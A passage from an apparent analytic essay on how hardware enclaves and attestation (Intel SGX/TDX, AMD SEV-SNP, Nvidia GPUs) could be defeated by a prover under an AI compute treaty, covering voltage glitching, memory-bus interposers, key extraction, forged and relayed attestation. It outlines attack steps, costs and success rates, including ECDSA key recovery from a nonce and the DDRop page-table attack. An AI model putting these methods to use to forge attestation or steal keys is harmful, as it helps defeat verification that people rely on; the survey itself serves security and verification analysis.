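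Tang and colleagues also got TrustZone to load software that they had signed themselves. The phone checks the software's signature using a number N that belongs to the vendor. They corrupted two bytes of N while the phone was rearranging it in memory. The new number was easy to factor, so they could produce signatures that matched it. The fault had to hit a step of about 65,000 clock cycles during a check lasting about 1.1 billion. They timed it by watching the cache, and it worked about once in 65 attempts.

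VoltJockey, by Pengfei Qiu and colleagues, changed the voltage instead of the clock speed, first against TrustZone and later against SGX. *V0LTpwn*, by Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019), also used software to change the results of calculations inside SGX enclaves, on several versions of Intel's processors, without crashing them.

Murdock and colleagues extracted whole keys from SGX using an undocumented voltage control. The control worked on every SGX processor they tested, all from Intel's Core range, but had no effect on the one Xeon server chip they tried, which did not have SGX. Their first attack on RSA corrupted both halves of the calculation and revealed nothing. When they instead restored the voltage a third of the way through, a single faulty result was enough to recover a 2,048-bit key.

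Plundervolt could also defeat an enclave's checks without breaking its cryptography. Murdock and colleagues wrote a sample enclave that checks a list of approved software authors before it lets a program run. The enclave uses multiplication to find each entry's address. A fault in that multiplication made it read memory outside the enclave, where the attackers had put an entry approving themselves. A treaty enclave that looks up approved models in a list could fail in the same way, although this attack needed a list of about 530,000 entries to work reliably.

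Intel could repair this flaw because the attack relied on a software control. New start-up firmware locks the control, and new microcode includes the lock's status in attestation reports. Intel also planned new keys for its attestation service. A verifier can therefore refuse reports from machines that still let software lower the voltage.

### Faults applied at the motherboard

Locking the software control does not stop someone who can open the case. The processor sends voltage commands to a regulator on the motherboard, and the regulator does not check where they come from. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) attached two wires to the connection between the processor and the regulator and sent their own commands from a device that cost about $30. They recovered an RSA key from an enclave on a machine with the software control locked. They also attacked an unmodified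 sample file-encryption enclave from Microsoft, getting a fault in less than 15 seconds and computing the AES key from it in about two minutes.

The wires also gave them better timing. Plundervolt needed more than 100,000 repetitions to corrupt a multiplication, while VoltPillager needed as few as 1,680. Chen and colleagues then found a new kind of error, in which low voltage seemed to delay a write to memory so that the next instruction read the old value. In one test, this error defeated a check on the length of data, and the enclave wrote past the limit.

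When Chen and colleagues reported the attack in March 2020, Intel replied that opening the case was outside SGX's threat model and that it would take no further action. Chen and colleagues had also found that the latest start-up firmware on two of their three test machines still let software lower the voltage. A verifier should therefore check the attestation report to see whether software can lower the voltage, and not assume that an updated machine is safe.

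Many server motherboards have a second connection to the voltage regulator, through a management bus. On the boards that Chen and colleagues tested, voltage commands sent over this bus overrode those from the processor. *PMFault* (2023) describes using a server's management interfaces to cause faults in its processor or permanently disable it. Operators use these interfaces to administer servers remotely, so an inspector might not be able to rule out this kind of attack even knowing that nobody had opened the case.

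### Glitching AMD's secure processor

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used similar equipment on AMD servers but attacked the secure processor, which sets up enclaves and signs attestation reports. This had two advantages over attacking an enclave directly. A single success could expose every enclave on the machine, and a failed attempt required only a restart.

The secure processor starts by running a small program that AMD built permanently into the chip. This program reads AMD's public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. It hashes the key and compares the hash with a value stored in the processor. If the two match, the program uses the key to check the signature on the firmware it loads next.

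Buhren and Krachenfels replaced the key in flash memory with their own and used it to sign their own firmware. The comparison should have rejected this key. But when they glitched the processor during the comparison by briefly cutting its voltage, the processor sometimes accepted the key and ran their firmware.

They did not need to know how the built-in program worked. The processor stops reading from flash memory while it checks the key, so they could tell when to cut the voltage. If it started reading again afterwards, the glitch had worked. If not, their equipment restarted the server and tried again, about once every three seconds. After they had tuned the timing and depth of the voltage drop, they got these results:

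| Processor generation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Zen 2 | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

These were all the generations that supported AMD's enclaves at the time. The low success rates are enough for an attacker, who needs only one success, and even on Zen 3 the average wait was 46.5 minutes. The main equipment was a $30 microcontroller, small enough to fit inside a server, and a $12 device for rewriting the flash memory. Preparing the Zen 3 server took less than four hours.

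On a Zen 2 server, Buhren and Krachenfels installed firmware that ignored the enclave owner's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the enclave's memory. Changing the firmware did not change the enclave's measurement, so a verifier would still have received a valid report. They also extracted the secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys. As proof, they used the keys to sign the title of their paper, and anyone can check those signatures against AMD's records.

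AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that a firmware update could restore security after an attestation key leaked. In simplified form, firmware components have version numbers from 0 to 255, and version v receives a secret that the chip has hashed 255 − v times. Version 8 can compute version 7's secret by hashing its own once more, but it cannot compute version 9's because that would require reversing a hash. If version 8's secret leaks, AMD can release version 9, and verifiers can reject anything older.

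Buhren and Krachenfels got around this by labelling their own firmware as version 255. They then obtained secrets from the chip that let them derive its attestation keys for every possible firmware version, including those AMD had not yet written, so no later update could make the keys useless.

An attacker could buy any AMD server processor that supports enclaves, extract its keys in private, and use them to sign false reports for a machine elsewhere. A customer who trusted such a report might accept a program written by the attacker and give it the key to an enclave's memory. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that attestation was broken on all three generations, because a valid signature no longer proved that a report came from a genuine AMD system.

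A treaty verifier could limit the damage by accepting reports only from a declared list of chips. But the prover owns those chips too, so it could extract their keys before inspectors first see the servers. Seals applied afterwards would not reveal this.

Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to AMD's desktop and laptop processors in *faulTPM*. The secure processor in these chips also acts as a Trusted Platform Module, which stores keys and records what software the computer started. The researchers extracted a secret unique to each chip that let them decrypt everything the module stored, and they used this to unlock a disk protected by Microsoft's BitLocker. The equipment cost about $195, most of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, they could attack an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. After that, they only had to copy the machine's flash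 memory to repeat the decryption, which took about 15 minutes.

### Repairs and glitch detectors

AMD could not fix existing chips with an update, because the vulnerable program cannot be changed. Jacob and colleagues expected no fix before the next processor generation. AMD acknowledged the 2021 findings but gave Buhren and Krachenfels no official statement. Its threat model for SEV-SNP already excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, which require similar access to the motherboard.

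Buhren and Krachenfels suggested deriving attestation keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive secrets derived from its own hash, so it could not sign reports as if it were AMD's. But every firmware update, even one unrelated to security, would change the keys.

Preventing the faults themselves is harder. Requiring the regulator to authenticate its commands would not be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Fixed voltage limits are also hard to set. Tang and colleagues pointed out that manufacturers usually learn a chip's limits only by testing it after production, and that these limits differ even between chips of the same design.

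A chip could instead monitor its own voltage and shut down if it detects a sudden drop, as many smartcards do. Nvidia has patented a design in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other's voltage. Intel has added detection circuits to its management engine, according to Jacob and colleagues. The management engine is Intel's counterpart to AMD's secure processor, so these circuits may not protect enclaves, which run on the main cores.

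A detector has to be fast to catch a voltage glitch. Chen and colleagues note that Intel's existing voltage readings update about 1,000 times a second, while a typical glitch could be as short as 20 microseconds, a fiftieth of the time between readings. Buhren and Krachenfels considered Nvidia's design promising but warned that some voltage drops might cause errors without triggering a particular detector.

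Attackers can also cause faults without touching the power supply. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists methods that leave the chip intact, such as electromagnetic pulses and extreme temperatures, and more invasive ones that use lasers or focused ion beams.

Little recent public evidence shows how well detectors would protect a server. *BarkBeetle* (2025) used voltage glitches to steal a simple machine-learning model from an RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The test board had built-in support for bypassing glitch detection, so the result does not show whether a working detector would have stopped the attack. *GlitchLab* (2026) automates the search for effective glitch settings on embedded devices, without needing source code or results from earlier tests. If such tools also work on server processors, they could help a prover find voltage drops that a detector misses, or help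 vendors find those gaps first.

Software can add some protection by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. In the experience of Chen and colleagues, an attacker is very unlikely to cause the same fault twice in nearby instructions, although they said this needed more study. Repetition might be practical for a small evaluation program, but protecting a large one would take much more work. Murdock and colleagues counted 203 multiplications in the supporting code alone that Microsoft supplies for enclaves. Repetition inside an enclave would not have protected AMD's attestation keys, because the glitch happens before any enclave starts.

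## Devices on the memory bus

A server's owner can also attack an enclave without tampering with the processor. The enclave's data crosses the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules, and the owner can insert a device called an interposer there to record or alter the traffic. Encryption is the main protection for this data, but today's servers use a weaker form than Intel's first enclaves did.

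### Why server enclaves gave up freshness

The original SGX kept a version number for each 64-byte block of protected memory and raised it whenever the processor wrote to the block. As Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024) explain in *Toleo*, the processor mixed this number into the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. It also mixed the number into an authentication code, a short check value stored with the data. If an attacker put back an old block, the code no longer matched the current version number.

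The version numbers were in ordinary memory too, so an attacker could try to restore an old number along with the old block. To prevent this, SGX arranged the numbers in a tree, with each node protecting eight nodes below it and the top kept inside the processor. To verify one block, the processor might have to check every level of the tree. The original SGX protected 128 MB, which is 8⁷ blocks, so a single read or write could need seven extra memory accesses. If the tree covered the 28 TB that a rack of servers might share, each read or write could need 13.

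The version numbers also take up about one byte for every nine bytes of data, or roughly 3 TB in a 28 TB system. Keeping the protected area small limited this overhead, but programs that needed more than 128 MB had to keep moving pages in and out of the area, and some ran five times slower.

Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021), Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain that this left only a small encryption delay on each memory access. They acknowledge that server SGX does not protect integrity or freshness against hardware attacks, and that it protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and cannot watch it change.

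Intel did keep replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server. That required much less overhead, because a link needs only a running counter at each end, while memory needs a version number for every block.

Server SGX and TDX now encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, as is AMD's memory encryption. Because these schemes don't use version numbers, an observer can recognise repeated values, and an active device can make the processor accept old ones.

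### Reading memory with a dictionary

AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Intel (2026) acknowledges in *Intel® Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* that someone who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block of memory. For example, if an enclave writes either "yes" or "no" to the same address, the observer sees one of two ciphertexts and can't decrypt either. But once the observer learns which is which, perhaps by sending the enclave a question with a known answer, they can read every later answer.

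This works only if a block has few possible values. Model weights are mostly safe from it, because a block might hold eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. The attacker would do better to steal a key that protects the weights elsewhere, and the software that handles keys sometimes chooses from a short list of values.

In elliptic-curve signing, for example, the software picks a secret random number k, called a nonce, for each signature and multiplies a point on the curve by it. To save time, it first prepares a table of multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up an entry. With four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit nonce requires 64 lookups.

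For the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matched them with the values the program fetched. Each match revealed a few bits of k. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because it still has to store the chosen value in memory.

### From one nonce to the private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer hashes the message to get h, derives r from the nonce k, and uses the private key d to calculate

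s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

Here n is a public constant, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts. Anyone with the message and its signature knows h, r and s, which leaves k and d as the only unknowns. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d, so anyone who learns k can calculate the private key:

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

In a toy example, n = 13, d = 9, k = 4, r = 7 and h = 3. Then h + r·d is 66, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The signer needs an s for which 4s also leaves a remainder of 1, so s = 10. An attacker who knows k calculates 10 × 4 − 3 = 37, which leaves 11. The private key d is the number that also leaves 11 when multiplied by 7. It is 9, because 7 × 9 = 63 = 4 × 13 + 11.

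One signature is enough if the attacker has the whole nonce. TDXdown needed far more because it learned only a little about each nonce.

### From a $170,000 analyser to second-hand parts

Early attacks on the memory bus seemed too expensive to worry most users. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes one called Membuster. It worked against the original SGX, despite the version numbers and the tree, by reading only the addresses on the bus. The processor has to send these unencrypted because ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt them.

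Lee and colleagues monitored a spell checker as it looked up words in its dictionary. They recovered 96% of a random 10,000-word document and 85% of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the book from the page-fault experiments. The novel was harder because it repeats many words, which the processor often had in its cache and did not need to fetch again. To get these results, they also needed administrator rights and a modified SGX driver, which they used to push more of the program's reads onto the bus. Without such techniques, they recovered 44% of the random document.

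The attack slowed the spell checker by up to 36%, but it did not interrupt the enclave or cause page faults. An enclave that checks for those signs of tracing would not have detected it.

The $170,000 that people often cite for Membuster was the purchase price of one signal analyser. Lee and colleagues also found less capable analysers for rent at $6,500 to $8,000 a month, and did their own tests with equipment from the memory maker SK Hynix. According to Chuang and colleagues, services that relied on enclaves often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

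That argument became much weaker in October 2025, when researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap. Their interposer read the encrypted data as well as the addresses. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

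WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. Later that month, the same group's TEE.fail extended the attack to the newer DDR5, again for under $1,000. TEE.fail needs a modified operating system kernel as well as an interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, but the researchers could watch only one memory channel, so they worked out which addresses led to that channel and had the kernel put the enclave's important data there. They then emptied the cache to force the data onto the bus, and controlled when the enclave ran so that their recording started at the right moment. According to an account in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

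The researchers used this to steal a key from the Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any SGX or TDX software without running it in an enclave. The stolen key also helped them pass Nvidia's attestation. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a verifier who rejects outdated firmware would still have accepted the forgeries.

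Chuang and colleagues also took keys directly from other enclaves. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL in a confidential virtual machine, despite AMD's ciphertext hiding. On an Intel machine, they took a private key from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's validators. Better protection for Intel's own signing enclaves would not have prevented this. A prover could try the same method on the keys that protect test questions or another state's weights as they are sent into an enclave.

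Key theft is a particular problem for a treaty because a prover could install the device, steal a key and remove the device before inspectors arrive. Intel could make machines obtain new keys, as it did after SGAxe, but the same device could probably steal those too.

### Making the processor accept old data

An active device can tamper with memory as well as read it. BadRAM, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in 2024, cost about $10 and did not need an interposer. They changed the size recorded on a memory module so that the processor treated the module as larger than it was, and two addresses then led to the same place in memory. AMD's ownership table protects enclave data by address, so a hypervisor could reach the data through the other address, copy the ciphertext and put it back later. BadRAM used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation.

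Intel's server enclaves had defences against this. Johnson and colleagues had recognised that removing the tree would make duplicate addresses dangerous. Intel's firmware therefore checks for them when the machine starts, and the hardware stores a bit with each memory block to show whether protected software wrote it. AMD added its own start-up check after BadRAM.

A device that behaves normally at start-up can pass such a check. Battering RAM, published in 2025, was an interposer that KU Leuven researchers built for less than 50 euros. It let the server start normally, then redirected some memory addresses to others so that the attacker could replay old ciphertext. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it worked against SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 machines.

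Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the attackers could read and write an SGX enclave's data as plaintext. This is easier because Intel uses a single key for all the SGX enclaves on a machine. If an attacker's enclave later occupies the same address as the victim's and the victim's old data is still there, the processor will decrypt it for the attacker.

DDR5 memory sends addresses in a different format, which blocked this trick. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another approach. An interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it, then suppresses the module's error signal. The processor carries on as if the write had succeeded, and when it next reads that address, it gets the old value, which decrypts correctly. This could leave a running total of chip-hours too low.

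The most serious results were on Intel TDX, where each confidential virtual machine has an encrypted page table that only Intel's module may change. The attack on it works as follows:

1. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine of their own and prepares a page of memory whose contents will decrypt to false page-table entries.
2. The hypervisor gives that page to Intel's module for use in the machine's page table.
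3. The module tries to fill the page with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
4. The module now uses the attacker's entries, which can give the attacker's machine access to any address in memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. They used it to overwrite a victim virtual machine's encrypted settings with data that decrypted to noise, which turned on debugging in about half of attempts. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings without changing the victim's attestation reports. They also took a virtual machine of their own that contained a backdoor and replaced its measurement with that of an approved machine, and Intel's module then produced a valid report for it.

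TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds an authentication code of about 28 bits to each 64-byte block. This prevents the debugging attack, because the victim's data has a different key from the attacker's. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because all the data in that attack belongs to the attacker's own virtual machine. The code does not include a version number, so an old block still matches its old code.

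The parts for a DDRop device cost $159 when bought in a batch for ten devices, excluding labour and development. The team has published the designs, firmware and attack code, so others can skip most of the development. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which might have given them away. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

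| Attack | Year | Cost of equipment | Needed besides physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | 2019 | $170,000 to buy an analyser, or from $6,500 a month to rent one | Administrator rights and a modified driver for the best results | Text recovered from memory addresses |
| BadRAM | 2024 | About $10 | Control of the host's software | False SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under $50 | Control of the host's software | Read and write access to SGX enclaves; SEV-SNP also broken |
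| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Control of the operating system | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | A modified kernel | Theft of Intel's certification key for a machine, and of signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Forged TDX measurements; access to other enclaves in the default mode |

A prover already controls all this software on its own servers. Cost would not deter a state either, even at Membuster's price. The cheaper devices matter more for the skill and space they require. Their builders were mostly university researchers, and although TEE.fail still needed bulky equipment, DDRop is a compact board that someone can install in minutes. Inspectors could look for an interposer, but unlike with a stolen key, they would have to find it while the prover was using it or rely on tamper-evident seals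 on the case.

### What Intel and AMD offer

AMD and Intel both responded to BadRAM with fixes, probably because firmware checks were enough to block it. They have mostly declined to address interposer attacks. AMD wrote in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its earlier position but confirmed that TEE.fail affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6.

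Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest accepting reports only from processors in physically secure places, or from a list of approved processors. This could help a company that trusts the security of its cloud provider's building, but it would do little for a verifier whose approved processors are all in the prover's building.

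According to Intel's memory-protection paper, first issued a month after TEE.fail and revised in April 2026, neither TDX mode protects against replay by a physical attacker, and both provide only partial confidentiality. The default mode provides no integrity against physical attacks, and the optional mode provides some. This is weaker protection than De Meulemeester and colleagues suggested when they credited TDX with integrity in their comparison. The optional mode also stores its integrity codes in space that servers normally use to correct memory errors, so operators who turn it on give up some reliability.

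Intel advises programmers to mix random data into sensitive blocks to make ciphertext dictionaries less useful. For example, a program could store an eight-byte secret beside an eight-byte random number, giving each secret 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts. The random number has to change with every write, and the data in this example takes up twice as much memory. This method may be acceptable for a few keys, but it would be hard to apply throughout an AI system, and it does not stop an attacker from replaying old data.

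Intel's firmware also locks the memory settings before it enables SGX or TDX. Johnson and colleagues had listed an attack in which software changes a module's settings so that writes do not last, which is similar to what DDRop does with hardware. The lock could become important if attackers learn to reprogram the memory controller. In August 2026, a researcher known as xoreaxeaxeax published *skitter-creek-bath-salts*, a project on "unlocking everything on the CPU" through the way the controller scrambles data. Its short description does not mention enclaves, and it is unclear whether the technique would work after the firmware locks the settings. If it did, a prover might tamper with enclave memory without installing a device.

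Researchers have proposed several ways to restore freshness on large machines. Dong and colleagues would keep compressed version numbers in a separate trusted memory device that would be destroyed if anyone tampered with its internal connections. They calculate that 168 GB of this memory could protect 28 TB of ordinary memory and would slow programs by about 2%. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) reports replay protection with a slowdown of about 10% compared with AES-XTS. *SecDDR* (2022) instead proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module.

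These designs need new hardware, so they cannot protect servers already in use. But a treaty might not need them for everything. A log of declarations depends on a key, a counter and a few hashes, which would fit easily in the 128 MB that the original SGX could protect. The old SGX chips would be a poor choice, since Foreshadow and Plundervolt both extracted keys from them, but a new chip could use the same kind of integrity tree for a small amount of memory. The tree's version numbers did not stop Membuster, which watched the addresses on the memory bus, so the new chip would still have to hide its memory addresses or avoid accesses that depend on secrets.

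## Forged and relayed attestation, and AI accelerators

A prover that has stolen an attestation key can use hardware with no enclave to keep signing reports about software that never ran. No improvement to memory protection would help once the key is stolen. The theft has a more lasting effect than reading one evaluation's test questions, which gives the prover an advantage only in that evaluation.

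Chuang and colleagues used forged Intel reports against BuilderNet, a group of servers that assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX. They showed that a malicious operator could extract the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. WireTap, their group's earlier attack, took under 45 minutes to get a key, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's verification library accepted the forgeries, and the researchers used one to join Secret's test network, which then gave them the seed for its shared secrets.

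The number of machines a stolen key can impersonate depends on the vendor's certificates. Under Intel's first design, one key could impersonate any number of machines. Current attestation reports or their certificates include an identifier unique to the processor. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that a stolen key stays tied to the identifier of the machine it came from. A verifier with a list of identifiers would therefore notice if 1,000 servers all reported the same identifier.

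In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, the prover would need 1,250 keys. If each key took 45 minutes, one team working around the clock would need 39 days and ten teams would need four days. The prover could finish before declaring the machines.

### From the vendor's root key to the report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, traces Nvidia's chain of certificates on an H100, a Hopper GPU. It is a later version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The chain has five certificates, for Nvidia's root, the chip model, the factory's provisioning service, the individual chip and its attestation key. The chip derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, which is similar to what Buhren and Krachenfels had suggested for AMD. Altered firmware should therefore produce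 a different key, but anyone who extracted the fused secret could probably calculate the key for any firmware.

After checking the signature, the verifier compares the GPU's measurements with a list of approved values, which Nvidia signs through a separate chain. The prover or the vendor could undermine the result at several points:

| Point in the chain | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
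| Root key and the keys just below it | The vendor | A thief, an insider or a government order produces certificates for keys that are not in any chip |
| Device key | The chip, and perhaps the factory | The chip's owner extracts it, or someone keeps a copy from the factory |
| Attestation key | The chip, or an enclave running on it | The chip's owner extracts it |
| Approved measurements | The vendor | The vendor approves altered firmware |
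| Revocation service | The vendor | A stolen key stays valid, or an honest chip loses its certificate |

Vendors differ in what key material they keep. Nvidia states that its factory destroys all other copies of the device key, but outsiders cannot check that a factory has done so. Sakurai writes of enclaves in general that the vendor knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. AMD also offers cloud companies a special attestation key, derived from a seed that AMD stores for each company.

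The United States and China would face different risks in an agreement. The American government could order an American vendor to certify false keys, so China would have more reason to distrust reports from American data centres. The United States would worry more about China extracting keys from Chinese-owned chips. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust by requiring keys from several parties. Another option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences, so the factory does not have to install a key. Inspectors could also record each chip's public key on their first visit and reject keys that appear later. That would block most false certificates, but it would not stop the prover from using a key it had already extracted.

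### Revoking a key nobody knows is stolen

Revocation depends on somebody telling the vendor about the theft. Sakurai notes that the vendor may then take time to act, and proposes that the organisation running the machines publish its own revocation list. That makes sense for a bank that discovers an intruder, but a treaty verifier couldn't rely on such a list because the organisation running the machines may be the thief.

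Signatures made with a stolen attestation key are as valid as legitimate ones, so they would not look suspicious to the verifier. Researchers who steal keys publish their results, but a state would keep the theft secret. The verifier might learn of it years later from a defector or an intelligence service, and revoking the key then would not make the earlier records trustworthy.

The verifier should at least be able to reject a key without waiting for the vendor. It should also not treat the vendor's revocations as proof of cheating, because a mistaken or politically motivated revocation would make an honest prover look guilty.

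### Relaying another machine's report

A prover without a stolen key can try a relay, in which it passes the verifier's request to a genuine enclave elsewhere and presents that enclave's report as its own. A fresh random number in the request does not prevent this, because the prover can pass the number on too.

Researchers reported this weakness in attested TLS to an affected vendor in October 2025, and the vendor announced it publicly in February 2026. TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an enclave's report to the connection, so that the client knows its data will go to approved software. For this to work, something has to tie the report to that particular connection.

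Suppose the report contains only the random number that the client sent in the handshake. Sardar (2026), who led the research at TU Dresden, gives the attack in outline:

1. The client connects to the attacker's machine and sends its random number.
2. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a valid report containing the number.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client, which accepts it and sends its data to the attacker.

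Including the server's public key in the attestation report makes a relay attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, included the key but was still open to relay attacks, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-33697. Lutra Security's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker who extracts the temporary private key can relay the session, because the report is tied to that key and not to the connection. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel machines.

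*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection during the handshake. It proves all seven insecure using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

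As a remedy, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, with different secrets, so the enclave's report will not match the client's connection.

Sakurai considers the problem narrower, because if the report covers the server's certificate, a relay requires a leaked key, and in a sound enclave such a leak would require a physical attack. Sardar points out that the key could also leak through a bug in the enclave's program or through a system that installs the key from outside while the program runs. A treaty has to allow for all three kinds of leak.

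The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues contrast this with 5.9 for Fabricked, which forges AMD attestation, while WireTap and TEE.fail have no catalogue number of their own. For a treaty, I would rank them in the reverse order, because a software update can fix the protocol but not memory encryption.

With the protocol fixed, the verifier can confirm that its connection ends in the enclave that signed the report, but not which building that enclave is in.

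### Proofs of location

Most current proposals establish who manages a machine and infer its location from that. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate containing each processor's identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the attestation report. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Both are meant to reassure customers that a machine is in a well-guarded data centre, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Under a treaty, the organisation signing the certificates would be the prover itself.

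The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a treaty needs. Several independent organisations keep a shared register that links processor identifiers to physical locations. According to Sakurai, the evidence for an entry can include a member's visit or a tamper-evident radio tag, and adding an entry requires a majority vote. Treaty inspectors could keep such a register, but it would show only where a chip was when they last saw it, so they would need seals to show that it had stayed there.

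Network checks are cheaper but weaker. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that requires a machine's later attestation requests to come from the same internet address, but a prover that runs its own network could forward traffic through that address. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by small timing differences in its memory and tying it to a network location. This needs no vendor key, so it would appeal to a state that distrusts American vendors.

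Signal speed puts a firmer limit on how far away the replying chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 100 km. The prover can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. The verifier would need a trusted clock near the data centre and a chip that replies very quickly. Some proposals use a separate security chip, but Sakurai cites measurements of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the signed reports involved, longer than the 200 milliseconds a signal would need to reach the other side of the world and return.

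A timing test also shows only where the key is. If the prover has copied a chip's key to an ordinary computer in the right building, that computer will pass.

### What Nvidia's confidential mode protects

The GPUs that a treaty would monitor cannot form a complete enclave on their own. According to Intel's documentation, they depend on a confidential virtual machine on the central processor. Software in that virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a firewall hides from the host. Counters on each channel let the GPU reject old messages.

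New measurements support the view that data in GPU memory is unencrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU. In confidential mode, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed and a memory test at 91%, while transfers from the central processor fell to about a fifth of normal speed. Yin and Wang conclude that the memory is protected by a firewall and is not encrypted. Speed alone cannot prove this, since fast encryption hardware might also slow the GPU only slightly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* also contradicts it, saying that Nvidia's reports confirm that memory encryption is active.

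Unencrypted GPU memory is still harder to tap than a server's main memory because it sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. Gu and colleagues treat attacks that open the package as out of scope because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state could afford to destroy many chips while learning to open the package, but it would need to keep one working to read its memory.

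Hopper does not encrypt the links between GPUs, so they are more exposed than Blackwell's. Its multi-GPU mode assigns a whole group of GPUs to one customer, but a prover could still try to tap the links. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second over Blackwell's encrypted links between two B300s in one confidential virtual machine.

Even on Blackwell, host software called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can exchange data. Attestation does not cover that software or the routing tables it writes. To verify a treaty limit on how many GPUs may train a model together, inspectors would need to know which GPUs can exchange data, including over the networks between servers, which Yin and Wang did not test.

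### Passing Nvidia's attestation without an enclave

Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking an Nvidia chip. They used the Intel key they had stolen to forge reports for dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX. They then presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. In their demonstrations, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a chatbot interface both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran with no enclave protection.

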